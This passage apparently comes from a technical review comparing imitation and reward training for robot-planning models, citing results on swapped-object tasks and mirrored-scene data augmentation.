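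A system that did practise gives a more modest result. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters to plan a robot's actions, first by copying recordings from a larger planner and then by reward. In 800 LIBERO-PRO episodes with swapped objects or changed instructions, its success rate rose from 18.1% to 65.1% after copying and to 71.0% after reward, so most of the gain came from copying. The reward-trained planner solved 121 episodes that the planner trained only by copying had failed, but failed 74 that the earlier planner had solved. Because the reward training followed copying, the result does not show what reward would have achieved alone.

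Demonstrations can also teach much more than they usually do. Chen and colleagues argue that robot policies learn to replay movements because each instruction goes with almost the same movement throughout the training data. They still used cloning, but added mirrored or shifted versions of each scene in which the same instruction required a different movement. When training also paired each original with its altered version, π0.5's average success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. Collecting the same number of demonstrations in varied layouts raised a real robot's success with new positions from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40.

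In the first attempt at mirroring, success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Flipping one group of scenes from front to back had changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. The policy could no longer rely on the instruction alone, and it had too little visual evidence to choose between the two movements. Reward training would face the same difficulty in scenes that look alike but need different actions.

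These gains came from cloning, so a policy's tendency to replay memorised movements is not by itself evidence that reward teaches meaning better. A fair comparison would train policies with each signal on the same varied scenes, with several possible targets in each. It would also run crossed tests and record which object the robot went for as well as whether it finished the task. Liu and colleagues, Poyarkov and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues all trained robots by trial and error, but none ran a crossed test.
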